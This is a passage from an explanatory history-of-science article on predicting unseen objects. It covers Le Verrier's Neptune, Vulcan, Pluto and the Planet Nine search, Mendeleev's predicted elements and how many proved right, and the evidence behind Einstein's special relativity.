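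distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has *n* = 0, the Earth *n* = 1, and so on outwards, with *n* = 3 for the asteroids. The rule gives 19.6 au for Uranus, close to the true 19.2 au, and 38.8 au for the next planet.

Le Verrier did not fully trust earlier work on Uranus, so he first built a new theory of its motion. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), his calculations fill about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand. On 1 June 1846 he announced a position for the undiscovered planet, with an estimated error of about 10 degrees. On 31 August he refined the position and added that the planet should look like a small disc through a good telescope.

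He made no observations for this. Some of the data came from people who had mistaken Uranus for a star, but some came from a campaign Airy had led at Greenwich to observe Uranus deliberately.

### The night of 23 September 1846

Astronomers admired Le Verrier's June prediction, but few of them looked for the planet. Airy took it more seriously because it closely matched a position Adams had given him privately. Airy had also asked both men whether their theories explained the error in Uranus's distance. Adams did not reply, while Le Verrier answered at once and convincingly.

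Airy persuaded James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory, to begin a search on 29 July. Challis recorded Neptune on 4 August and again on 12 August without realising it. He compared the two nights' lists of stars to test his method, but was satisfied by number 39 and stopped before reaching Neptune, which was number 49. Adams also made the search harder by sending him new positions that differed by some 20 degrees.

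On 23 September Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for the planet. The director, Johann Encke, was celebrating his 55th birthday and let Galle use the telescope. Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, first searched for a disc but found none. D'Arrest then suggested comparing the stars with a chart. They found a new one in Encke's office, drawn by Carl Bremiker for the Berlin Academy, that happened to cover the right region. Galle read out positions while d'Arrest checked them against the chart, and just after midnight they came to a star that was not on it. By the next night it had moved. Galle wrote to Le Verrier, "The planet whose position you predicted really exists."

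Le Verrier predicted that the planet would be at longitude 325°58′ as seen from the Sun. It was at 326°57′, about one degree away, or twice the width of the full Moon. The chart made the search quick. Challis did not think to use a chart of that part of the sky, so he had to record every star twice and look for one that had moved.

British astronomers soon claimed that Adams deserved a share of the credit. Krajnović credits Le Verrier with the prediction, based partly on files that went missing from Greenwich for over 30 years and turned up in Chile in 1999. Adams had published nothing on the planet before its discovery, and the date on his key note is vague and in someone else's handwriting.

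### A wrong orbit and a right direction

Adams and Le Verrier both got Neptune's orbit badly wrong. The table uses figures collected by Krajnović. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle; a circle's is 0.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (au) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance in 1846 (au) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
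| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Neptune = 1) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1 |

The calculation gave the right direction for Neptune because the direction of its pull on Uranus depends on which planet is ahead. Uranus moves faster and overtakes Neptune about once every 171 years. Neptune pulls Uranus forward as it catches up, then back once it has passed. A forward pull also enlarges the inner planet's orbit, as Airy explained in a textbook quoted in DIO's *They Told The Story*, and this accounts for the error he found in Uranus's distance.

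The pull is strongest around conjunction, when Uranus overtakes the unseen planet and the two are closest, in the same direction from the Sun. The date when Uranus switches from speeding up to slowing down is therefore the date of conjunction, and Uranus's position on that date gives the direction of the unseen planet.

Le Verrier had to project his planet's position only 24 years forward from the conjunction of about 1822. Neptune moves about 52 degrees in that time. At its average speed, Le Verrier's planet would have moved 40 degrees, and Galle would have pointed his telescope well away from Neptune. But Le Verrier's fit had given the planet an eccentric orbit that brought it closest to the Sun, where planets move fastest, during those years, so it moved about 49 degrees.

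To reproduce the motion of Uranus, both predicted orbits had to run near Neptune's real one while Neptune was pulling hardest, so their agreement with Neptune's position was not a coincidence. Their incorrect eccentricities offset much of the error in their average distances from the Sun.

The timing was lucky, though. Lick Observatory's *project one* notes that such a strong disturbance occurs only once per conjunction, and this one occurred 41 years after Herschel found Uranus.

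### Was it a "happy accident"?

Once astronomers had a rough orbit for Neptune, the American astronomer Sears Cook Walker calculated the planet's past positions and looked for it in old star catalogues. He found that Joseph Lalande had recorded Neptune on 8 and 10 May 1795 and marked the observations as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. (Galileo had also recorded it, more than two centuries before its discovery.) With positions spanning half a century, Walker could show that the orbit was nearly circular and only 30 au from the Sun.

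The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce concluded that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had calculated and that Galle had found it by a "happy accident". Le Verrier's planet had a 217-year period, so it would orbit the Sun twice in roughly the time Uranus takes to orbit five times. Regular alignments like that can build up large effects, which Le Verrier had left out. Neptune's real period is close to twice that of Uranus, which produces different effects. Peirce at first denied that Neptune was causing the irregularities in Uranus's motion at all.

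He changed his mind about that. He got Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton, and with the right mass and orbit he found that Neptune accounted for the errors in Uranus's motion. It even accounted for the 1690 observation, which had fitted worst in both Le Verrier's and Adams's solutions.

The rest of the charge seems fair. Le Verrier got Neptune's orbit wrong, and an observer using his orbit forty years later would have missed the planet by more than ten degrees. Astronomy (2022) also attributes part of the prediction's accuracy to coincidences, particularly the near 2:1 ratio of Neptune's and Uranus's orbital periods. But Le Verrier told Galle where to look in 1846, and the observations of Uranus determined that direction fairly well.

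The existing evidence was clearly enough to propose a planet, but it is harder to say whether it justified believing in one before Galle looked. Airy thought it worth a search, while Encke had not thought much of the idea before the letter came. Much depended on how far one trusted Newton's law, and the failure of Le Verrier's next prediction, Vulcan, shows why that was a serious question.

### Vulcan

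Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before Uranus, and he returned to it afterwards. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly around the Sun with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but in 1859 Le Verrier found that 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. He again kept Newton's law of gravity and inferred unseen matter, this time a planet or a belt of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit.

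Edmond Lescarbault, a French country doctor with his own small observatory, had seen an object cross the face of the Sun on 26 March 1859. When he heard of Le Verrier's theory, he wrote to him. Le Verrier visited Lescarbault that December, believed him and announced the discovery on 2 January 1860. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan, and Lescarbault received the Legion of Honour.

Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades. During the total eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported unknown objects near the Sun, but nobody could confirm these or any other sightings. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's motion without it.

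Le Verrier made the same kind of argument for Neptune and Vulcan. Each time, a well-tested theory left a small error, and he had to choose between a hidden mass and a change to the law of gravity. He chose the hidden mass both times, and was right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan. An astronomer in 1859 could not have told from the reasoning alone that Vulcan would turn out differently, and the success with Neptune made Vulcan easier to believe in.

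The prediction of Vulcan was vaguer than that of Neptune, however. Uranus's departures from its predicted path grew and shrank over the decades, and their timing showed in which direction the unseen planet lay. Mercury's error was a steady drift, which could have come from a light planet, a heavier one at a different distance, or a ring of small bodies. Le Verrier could not calculate from the drift where Vulcan would be on a given night, so a failed search proved little. This helps to explain why the idea lasted so long.

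### Planet X and Pluto

Even after astronomers accounted for Neptune's pull, small discrepancies seemed to remain in the motion of Uranus. In the early 1900s the American astronomer Percival Lowell used them to calculate the position of a further planet, which he called Planet X. He died in 1916 without finding it. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, searching from Lowell's observatory, discovered Pluto about six degrees from one of the predicted positions. This appeared to repeat the successful prediction of Neptune.

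But Pluto was far too light. Lowell's calculation required a planet several times as massive as the Earth, and the motion of Pluto's moon Charon, discovered in 1978, showed that Pluto has only about a five-hundredth of the Earth's mass. The discrepancies disappeared once astronomers had a better value for Neptune's mass, from Voyager 2's flyby in 1989. Peirce's "happy accident" describes Pluto much better than Neptune, because Lowell's anomaly came from errors in the data and Tombaugh found Pluto because he searched so much of the sky.

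### Planet Nine

In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of the California Institute of Technology proposed that a planet of about ten Earth masses orbits far beyond Neptune. They inferred it from a few small icy bodies on very long orbits, whose closest points to the Sun seemed to cluster in one direction.

Nobody doubted that Uranus was off its predicted path, but astronomers disagree about whether this clustering exists. They can see such bodies only when the bodies are near the Sun in their orbits, and only in the parts of the sky they have searched, so uneven searching could produce a false pattern.

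*Measuring Apsidal Clustering* (Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine, 2026) presents a way to remove the effect of where people searched. If a body's position and the size, shape and plane of its orbit are known, the orbit can point in only two directions, depending on whether the body is moving towards the Sun or away from it. A telescope is equally likely to detect the body in either case, so the method uses only which of the two directions is the real one for each body.

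With 25 bodies, this method gives clustering at 1.9 sigma, a measure of how unlikely the result would be by chance. Physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery. The method gave 2.7 sigma with 21 bodies, and two of the four added bodies caused nearly all of the drop. The bodies also narrow the direction of the clustering to only about half the sky, so Siraj and colleagues think earlier searches relied on maps of likely positions that were too narrow.

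Those searches have found nothing. *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine* (Brown, Holman and Batygin, 2024) ruled out 78 percent of the orbits and sizes that an earlier version of the theory allowed. *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets* (Holman, Napier and Kurlander, 2025) showed that the remaining possibilities lie mostly in the plane of the Milky Way, where crowded stars make a faint planet hard to spot.

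Planet Nine, if it exists, may already be recorded in archived images, as Neptune was in Lalande's catalogue, so finding it may not require new observations. *Multi-year stacking searches for solar system bodies* (2025) calculates that adding together six years of archived images along each possible orbit could find or rule out about 80 percent of the remaining possibilities. *Has Kronos devoured Planet Nine and its epigones?* (2026) takes an approach closer to Le Verrier's and examines how the planet's pull would affect Saturn's orbit.

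Meanwhile, astronomers have proposed more planets. Siraj and colleagues had earlier preferred one of 4.4 Earth masses at 290 au. In November 2026, Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner argued in *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System* for one of just 1 to 2 Earth masses. They simulated the solar system's 4.5-billion-year history with and without the planet and compared the results with the known distant bodies. Their planet accounts for orbits that Neptune could not have produced, and the case for it does not depend on the disputed clustering, but the simulations still don't match the observed range of orbit sizes. Some astronomers think a passing star, or the gravity of a massive belt of small bodies, could explain the orbits without a planet.

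The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began finding distant bodies in 2025, should show whether the clustering is real. *2026 ED138* (Holman, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible dwarf planet from a search of the observatory's early data that found 2,440 new bodies beyond Neptune. The object orbits at 43 au, too close to provide much evidence about Planet Nine. But earlier surveys missed it because it lies far south and near the crowded Milky Way, where much of the search for Planet Nine remains to be done.

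*Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (Cerati, 2026) reports that the published observations of most of Rubin's discoveries cover only weeks to a few months, while the orbits in the clustering argument take thousands of years. Cerati has found 517 of the new bodies in older images, which will help to determine their orbits more precisely. Nobody had found Planet Nine as of 30 November 2026, according to *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet* (Cooper, 2026).

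## How did Mendeleev predict unknown elements, and how many of his predictions were right?

Dmitri Mendeleev, a chemist in St Petersburg, could predict roughly what an unknown element would weigh and how it would react. He could not say which rocks contained it, whereas Le Verrier could tell an astronomer where to point a telescope. In 1871 Mendeleev described three unknown elements in detail, and chemists found all three within fifteen years. He also made at least a dozen less often mentioned predictions, more than half of which were wrong.

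### What Mendeleev had to work with

In early 1869 Mendeleev was writing a chemistry textbook and wanted a way to organise the 63 elements it covered. For most of them he had the atomic weight (the weight of an atom compared with hydrogen's), some physical properties, and the formulas of the compounds they form. The atomic weights came from half a century of careful laboratory work, as Lente (2019) notes in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*. Chemists did this work before there was a periodic table to test.

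Atomic weights had only recently become consistent. Water forms from 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it is H₂O, the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much, and chemists had used both figures. At a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860, the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro argued for settling such questions by weighing gases. Equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules, so comparing the weights of the gases gives the relative weights of their molecules. Mendeleev attended the congress, and most of the atomic weights he used in 1869 were sound.

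When Mendeleev listed the elements in order of atomic weight, similar ones came up at intervals. For example, lithium (7), sodium (23) and potassium (39) are all soft metals that react violently with water. He called this repetition the periodic law and put similar elements in the same column, which left some places empty.

Other chemists saw the same pattern. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, point out that William Odling had left spaces for missing elements in 1864 and John Newlands had predicted one with an atomic weight of 73, close to germanium's. The existing evidence was clearly enough to propose a periodic system, since several people did so independently. Mendeleev stood out because he treated the pattern as a law and was willing to reject measurements that conflicted with it.

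### Correcting the known elements

Mendeleev, in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, gives the metal indium as an example. Experiments showed that about 38 grams of indium combine with 8 grams of oxygen, but the formula of the oxide was uncertain. The atomic weight could therefore be 38 or some multiple of it:

| Formula of the oxide | Atomic weight | Does it fit the table? |
|---|---|---|
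| R₂O | 38 | No, potassium already has this place |
| RO | 76 | No, there is no space between zinc (65) and strontium (87) |
| R₂O₃ | 114 | Yes, between cadmium (112) and tin (118) |
| RO₂ | 152 | No, the free place needs about 162 |
| R₂O₅ | 190 | No, the neighbouring oxides are acidic and indium's is not |

Mendeleev concluded that indium's atomic weight is about 114, which is correct. By similar reasoning, he lowered beryllium's atomic weight from 14 to 9.4 and doubled uranium's from 120 to 240. Later measurements of beryllium chloride vapour confirmed the beryllium figure without relying on the periodic table.

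### Working out eka-silicon

Mendeleev named each missing element after a known one above it in the same family, adding a Sanskrit numeral as a prefix. Eka-silicon was the first missing element below silicon in its family. He estimated an element's properties from those of its neighbours on either side in its row and above and below it in its family. He tested this method on selenium, whose atomic weight was already known to be about 79. The atomic weights of its neighbours, sulphur (32), arsenic (75), bromine (80) and tellurium (127.5), average 78.6.

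For eka-silicon, the neighbours are silicon (28), tin (118), arsenic (75) and another missing element, eka-aluminium. The three known neighbours of eka-aluminium are aluminium (27.3), zinc (65) and indium (113), which average 68.4. With 68 for eka-aluminium, the sum for eka-silicon is:

(28 + 118 + 75 + 68) / 4 = 72.25

Mendeleev published values of "about" 68 and 72 without showing this calculation. Scerri and Worrall note that simple averages do not reproduce all his figures, so he evidently made other adjustments that he never explained.

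Mendeleev estimated eka-silicon's density from its atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. The atomic volume is 11 for silicon, 16 for tin, 9 for zinc and 14 for arsenic. He chose 13 for eka-silicon, and dividing its predicted atomic weight of 72 by 13 gives a density of about 5.5. He inferred the formulas of its oxide and chloride from silicon and tin, which are in the same column and both form oxides with two oxygen atoms and chlorides with four chlorine atoms.

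The table compares his predictions with the properties of germanium. Most of the measured values come from *Germanium, Ge, a New Nonmetallic Element*, a report by Winkler, the German chemist who discovered the element.

| Property | Eka-silicon (Es) | Germanium (Ge) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Oxide | EsO₂ | GeO₂ |
| Chloride | EsCl₄ | GeCl₄ |
| Density of the chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.89 |
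| Boiling point of the chloride | a little below 100 °C | about 80 °C |
| Melting point of the element | very high | about 950 °C |

Mendeleev was wrong about germanium's melting point. His German rival Lothar Meyer did better, using a graph of atomic volumes to predict that the element would melt easily.

Mendeleev predicted that eka-aluminium, now known as gallium, would have an atomic weight of 68 and a density of 6.0. The actual values are 69.7 and 5.9. He also expected its melting point to fall between those of aluminium and indium, but gallium melts at 30 °C, far below both. For eka-boron, now known as scandium, he relied mainly on the elements calcium (atomic weight 40) and titanium (48), and predicted an atomic weight of 44 and an oxide with the formula Eb₂O₃. Scandium has an atomic weight of 45 and its oxide is Sc₂O₃, although Scerri and Worrall list two mistakes in his predictions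 about its chemical behaviour.

### How chemists found the three elements

Paul Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who worked in a private laboratory in Cognac, found gallium in 1875. He had his own theory that families of elements contained gaps, and had been searching for new elements on and off for about fifteen years. In 1874 he began processing 52 kilograms of zinc ore. On 27 August 1875 he put a drop of solution in an electric spark and saw a faint violet line in its spectrum that matched no known element. The drop contained at most a hundredth of a milligram of gallium.

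In *About a New Metal, Gallium*, Lecoq de Boisbaudran says that he had not heard of Mendeleev's prediction, and that this may have helped him find gallium, because the prediction would have led him to look in the solid that ammonia precipitates, while small amounts of gallium stay in the liquid. Marshall and Marshall, in *Paul Emile (Francois) Lecoq de Boisbaudran 1838-1912*, credit the discovery to his skill with spectra and his own theory of them.

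Mendeleev read about the new metal, gallium, and wrote to the French Academy's journal that November to say that it was eka-aluminium. Lecoq de Boisbaudran suspected him of trying to claim the discovery, and at first maintained that the two elements had different properties. His first figure for gallium's density was too low. It is usually given as 4.7, though *Mendelejev and the Nobel Prize in chemistry* (Tansjö, 2001) gives about 3. Mendeleev, who had never seen gallium, replied that the figure had to be wrong. Lecoq de Boisbaudran measured the density again with pure metal, got 5.90 and 5.97, and wrote that Mendeleev's forecast was "exactly verified".

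Mendeleev's reasoning from the neighbouring elements had proved more accurate than an expert's direct measurement, though it took another measurement to show this. Scerri and Worrall think it very unlikely that Lecoq de Boisbaudran adjusted his result to agree with a famous man, because he went on insisting that the prediction would have hindered him.

In 1879 the Swedish chemist Lars Fredrik Nilson was extracting ytterbia, a rare substance, from two minerals. According to Atomistry's *Ekaboron*, he came across 0.3 grams of an unfamiliar oxide and named the element in it scandium. Nilson did not connect scandium with eka-boron, but Per Teodor Cleve, another Swede, soon isolated more of the oxide and recognised the match. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* says that Nilson had never heard of Mendeleev's table. That seems doubtful, since Nilson also worked on beryllium, whose atomic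 weight Mendeleev had changed to fit the table.

Clemens Winkler discovered germanium while analysing argyrodite, a new silver mineral that miners had found near Freiberg in Saxony in 1885. However carefully he analysed it, the components he identified added up to 6 to 7 percent less than its total weight. After several weeks he isolated the missing part, a new element. Because it resembled antimony, he thought it belonged between antimony and bismuth in the periodic table.

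Mendeleev didn't immediately recognise germanium as eka-silicon either. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev’s predictions*, reports that Mendeleev first suggested it was a missing relative of cadmium, and that Meyer and Victor von Richter proposed eka-silicon. After measuring its properties, Winkler agreed with them and wrote that the case showed "how treacherous it can be to build upon analogies".

None of the three chemists used Mendeleev's table to find his element, whereas astronomers found Neptune by using a prediction of its position. Scerri and Worrall describe Mendeleev's forecasts as prophecies that certain elements existed, without definite instructions for finding them. They also point out that Lecoq de Boisbaudran could have found gallium in 1868, in which case Mendeleev would have had one more known element to arrange and one fewer to predict.

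### The full record

Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, scored Mendeleev's named predictions. The table shows his results, with weights and dates mostly from Lente. "Dvi" and "tri" are Sanskrit for two and three.

| Prediction | Predicted weight | Element found | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | Gallium (1875) | 69.7 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | Scandium (1879) | 45.0 |
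| Eka-silicon | 72 | Germanium (1886) | 72.6 |
| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | Polonium (1898) | 209 |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | Protactinium (1913) | 231 |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | Rhenium (1925) | 186 |
| Eka-manganese | 100 | Technetium (1937) | 98 |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | Francium (1939) | 223 |
| Eka-molybdenum | 140 | None | |
| Eka-niobium | 146 | None | |
| Eka-cadmium | 155 | None | |
| Eka-iodine | 170 | None | |
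| Eka-caesium | 175 | None | |
| Coronium | 0.4 | None | |
| Ether | 0.17 | None | |

Eight of these fifteen predictions were right. Scerri, as quoted by Stewart, says that "a success rate of half is clearly not outstanding". The total depends on what counts as a prediction. In a reader's comment on Oxford University Press's *Dmitri Mendeleev’s lost elements*, Scerri counts nine right out of eighteen. Lente's longer list, which includes elements Mendeleev never named, has ten right out of twenty-four.

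Stewart argues for scoring the predictions more generously, because the five failures with atomic weights from 140 to 175 all come from one mistake about the lanthanides, a run of fifteen metals with very similar chemistry. Chemists in 1871 knew only a few of them. Mendeleev assumed that the table continued in its usual pattern through this region, so he expected, for example, a heavier relative of niobium at 146. The next relative of niobium is tantalum, at about 182, which was already in his table.

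Stewart thinks this mistake was unavoidable in 1869 but not in 1904, when Mendeleev published his last table with the region still mostly blank. By then chemists had identified thirteen of the rare metals and had enough evidence to correct the table. A year later the Swiss chemist Alfred Werner moved the lanthanides into their own block, much as modern tables do.

Stewart's grouping seems fair, but the five lesser successes should also count for less. Mendeleev mentioned them in passing without working out their properties, and Stewart thinks he was partly lucky with francium and protactinium, which lie beyond the lanthanides. The method worked best for gallium and germanium, which had well-understood elements around them.

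### The noble gases

Mendeleev did not predict the noble gases, a family of elements that hardly react with anything. In the early 1890s the British physicist Lord Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen taken from air was slightly denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. In 1894 he and the chemist William Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas, argon, which makes up about 1 percent of the air.

Argon's molecules weigh about 40, so its atomic weight would be 40 if each molecule were a single atom and 20 if it were a pair. Rayleigh and Ramsay measured the speed of sound in argon and used it to calculate the ratio of the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure to that needed at constant volume. They got 1.66, the value for molecules that move about but do not spin or vibrate, which pointed to single atoms. The periodic table had no free place at either weight.

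Mendeleev first suggested that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule, which would weigh 3 × 14 = 42. He changed his mind after Ramsay's laboratory found helium, neon, krypton and xenon. Argon and these gases formed a new column between the fluorine family and the sodium family. Scerri and Worrall argue that fitting argon into the table impressed chemists as much as Mendeleev's successful predictions did.

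Mendeleev could hardly have predicted this column with his method, because he found gaps by comparing an element's place with known members of the same family, and here the whole family was missing. The atomic weights didn't point to a gap either. Chlorine (35.5) and potassium (39), on either side of argon's place, differ by 3.5, but so do sulphur (32) and chlorine, which have no element between them.

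### Coronium and the ether

The discovery of the noble gases led Mendeleev to his strangest predictions. Many physicists still believed in the ether, the supposed carrier of light. Argon had long gone unnoticed in ordinary air, so Mendeleev reasoned that the ether might be an even lighter and less reactive gas. In 1904 he gave it a place in the table above helium. He put another element, coronium, between the ether and helium to account for a green line in the spectrum of the Sun's outer atmosphere.

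Mendeleev worked out the ether's weight from the ratios between the weights of successive noble gases. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Lente suggests that he found the next ratio by assuming that each increase is larger than the last by the same amount. The ratios increase by 0.59 and then by 7.35, which is 6.76 more. Adding 6.76 again makes the next increase 14.11 and the next ratio 9.5 + 14.11 ≈ 23.6. Helium weighs 4, so the ether would weigh at most 4 / 23.6 ≈ 0.17.

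This amounts to drawing a parabola through three points, which is possible for almost any three numbers, so the good fit was not evidence that the next ratio would be 23.6. For gallium and germanium, Mendeleev had estimated values between known ones, but here he extrapolated beyond the data to an element he had no chemical reason to expect. The green line turned out to come from iron atoms that had lost many of their electrons, and physicists gave up the ether as a material substance.

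### Tellurium and iodine

Two known elements, tellurium and iodine, were out of order by atomic weight from the start. Tellurium forms the same sorts of compounds as selenium, and iodine closely resembles bromine, so tellurium has to come before iodine in the table. But tellurium is heavier, with an atomic weight of about 128 against iodine's 127.

Tellurium is heavier than iodine, but Mendeleev correctly placed it before iodine and blamed the discrepancy on measurement error. His 1871 table gives tellurium a weight of 125. He later suggested that samples of tellurium contained some of its heavier undiscovered relative, dvi-tellurium. Trusting the table over measurements had worked for beryllium, uranium and the density of gallium, but the chemists' measurements of tellurium were right. Argon posed the same problem because it is heavier than potassium, the element after it. Mendeleev listed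 argon at 38, just below potassium's 39.1, although Rayleigh and Ramsay had measured 39.9.

The explanation came from experiments that the English physicist Henry Moseley began in 1913, six years after Mendeleev's death. Moseley measured the frequencies of the X-rays that different elements give off. He found that the frequency of the strongest line depends on a single whole number, *N*, which goes up by one from each element to the next:

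√frequency ∝ *N* − 1

This number, now called the atomic number, is the number of protons in the atom's nucleus. Tellurium is 52 and iodine is 53, so the chemical order was correct. Atomic weight also depends on neutrons, and atoms of one element can have different numbers of them. Tellurium on Earth consists largely of its heavier forms, so its average weight is greater than iodine's.

Atomic numbers also showed how many elements were missing. Atomic weights rise in uneven steps, so Mendeleev could not tell how many elements, if any, were missing within a wide step. Atomic numbers rise by one, so each skipped number means one missing element. Moseley's rule left a place for technetium at 43, but none for coronium or for an element lighter than hydrogen.

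## What evidence did Einstein use for special and general relativity?

When Albert Einstein developed special relativity, his 1905 theory of space, time and light, he could draw on nearly 180 years of observations and experiments on light and motion, several of which had failed to find what the experimenters were looking for. People often cite him as a scientist who worked from almost no data, which is misleading for special relativity but roughly fair for general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity.

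### Two theories that disagreed about motion

In Newton's mechanics only relative motion matters. No experiment with balls or pendulums in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship can show whether the ship is moving. Speeds also add, so a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h passes the platform at 105 km/h.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell combined electricity and magnetism in one set of equations. They describe light as a wave of electric and magnetic fields that travels at a fixed speed *c*, about 300,000 km/s. If speeds simply add, observers moving relative to one another should measure different speeds for the same light, and Maxwell's equations can hold exactly for only some of them. Physicists assumed that these observers were at rest in the ether. The Earth orbits the Sun at 30 km/s, so it should be moving through the ether, and a sensitive enough experiment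 with light should detect that motion.

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, began with the familiar observation that a current flows in a loop of wire when the wire and a magnet move towards each other. The strength of the current depends only on their relative motion. Einstein did not believe that this one effect had two causes, but the standard theory explained it differently depending on which object was moving through the ether. If the magnet was moving, its changing magnetic field created an electric field, which pushed the charges round the wire. If the wire was moving, there was no electric field, and the magnet acted directly on the moving charges.

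Michael Faraday had discovered these currents in 1831, so nobody needed a new measurement to see the problem. According to Weinstein's *From Drag to Invariance* (2025), Einstein wrote in 1920 that the example had played a crucial part in his thinking.

In a more famous story, the teenage Einstein imagined chasing a beam of light. If he caught up with it, he should see a wave standing still, which Maxwell's equations do not allow. The historian John Norton suspects that Einstein added the point about Maxwell's equations decades later. Weinstein finds this plausible but unproven, since no notebooks or drafts from those years survive.

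### What experiments on light had shown

In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley was trying to measure the yearly shift in the stars' positions that the Earth's motion should cause. He found that one star moved about 20 arcseconds each way over the year, but at the wrong times of year to be the shift he was looking for. Bradley realised that a telescope on a moving Earth has to lean slightly forward to catch the starlight, much as someone walking through rain tilts an umbrella. The angle in radians is about *v*/*c*, where *v* is the Earth's speed (30 km/s) and *c* is the speed of light (300,000 km/s). This gives one ten-thousandth of a radian, or 20.6 arcseconds. Astronomers call this effect stellar aberration.

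In 1810 the French physicist François Arago tested whether a prism bends starlight differently when the Earth is moving towards a star than when it is moving away. He expected a difference of about 6 arcseconds with one of his prisms and found none. Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained this in 1818 by supposing that moving glass drags the ether along, but only partly. Light travels at *c*/*n* in a material at rest, where *n* is the material's refractive index (1.33 for water). If the material moves at speed *v* in the same direction as the light, Fresnel's formula is:

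speed of light = *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²)

Light in flowing water should therefore gain about 43 percent of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851 by sending one beam of light with a fast current and another against it, then combining them and measuring how far the interference pattern moved. The result agreed with Fresnel's formula and ruled out both full drag and no drag. But the explanation was hard to accept because refractive index varies with colour, so the water would have to drag a different amount of ether for each colour of light.

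Fizeau's result also ruled out the simplest way of reconciling Maxwell's theory with Newton's mechanics. For a time Einstein favoured an emission theory, in which light leaves its source at speed *c* relative to the source, like a bullet from a gun. This would have kept the ordinary addition of speeds and removed the need for an ether. But light in moving water would then gain the water's full speed, and Fizeau would have seen a shift 2.3 times as large as he did. Einstein also could not find wave equations for light that might travel at any speed, and he abandoned the theory.

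### Relative simultaneity

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz found a way to derive Fresnel's formula without any dragging of the ether. In a book published in 1895, he replaced the time *t* in his equations for moving bodies with a "local time":

*t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*²

Here *x* is the position along the direction of motion. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical convenience, but a short calculation shows how much it explains. Suppose that for someone moving with the water, light travels at *c*/*n* when timed in local time. The distance it covers relative to the water is *x* − *vt*, so:

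*x* − *vt* = (*c*/*n*)(*t* − *vx*/*c*²)

Solving for the light's speed relative to the laboratory gives:

*x*/*t* = (*c*/*n* + *v*) / (1 + *v*/*nc*) ≈ *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²)

This is Fresnel's formula. Ordinary time would give *c*/*n* + *v*, which Fizeau had ruled out, so the difference between the two formulas comes entirely from local time. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) describes Norton's argument that aberration and Fizeau's result, interpreted using Lorentz's theory, gave Einstein evidence that time is relative. If Norton is right, Einstein used evidence that was more than fifty years old in 1905, including a result Fizeau had obtained to test a theory of the ether.

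Einstein treated local time as real time, the time that clocks moving with the water would show. He based his theory on two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and light in empty space travels at *c* regardless of how its source moves. Together they imply that every such observer measures the same speed for light. This is possible only if observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

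Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage. For the passengers, the light reaches both ends at once. Someone on the platform also sees the light travel at *c* in both directions, but the back wall is moving towards it and the front wall away from it, so the light reaches the back wall first. No experiment can show that either observer is wrong. Clocks that the passengers have set to agree will disagree for the person on the platform by about *vL*/*c*², where *L* is the distance between them. For two clocks 300 km apart, moving at the Earth's orbital speed, the difference is a tenth of a microsecond, which is too small for anyone to have noticed in daily life.

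The rest of the theory follows from the same two principles, including the predictions that moving clocks run slow and moving objects shorten. The two explanations of the current in the wire describe the same effect, because a field that is purely magnetic for one observer is partly electric for another.

According to Weinstein, Einstein had a rough draft of his special relativity paper in May 1905 and submitted it on 30 June. Norton thinks Einstein used the discussion of clocks and light signals to explain a conclusion he had already reached through years of work on electrodynamics. If so, he did not discover the theory through this thought experiment.

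### Did the Michelson–Morley experiment matter?

Many textbooks present special relativity as a response to an experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley carried out in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves back and forth along two arms at right angles, and recombined them. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed *v*, the round trips along arms of length *L* should take:

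- (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/*c*²) along the direction of motion
- (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/2*c*²) across it

The difference is one part in 200 million. Earlier experiments had looked for effects of about one part in 10,000, and Fresnel's formula explained why they had found nothing. Michelson and Morley looked for the smaller effect and found far less than they expected, which the formula could not explain.

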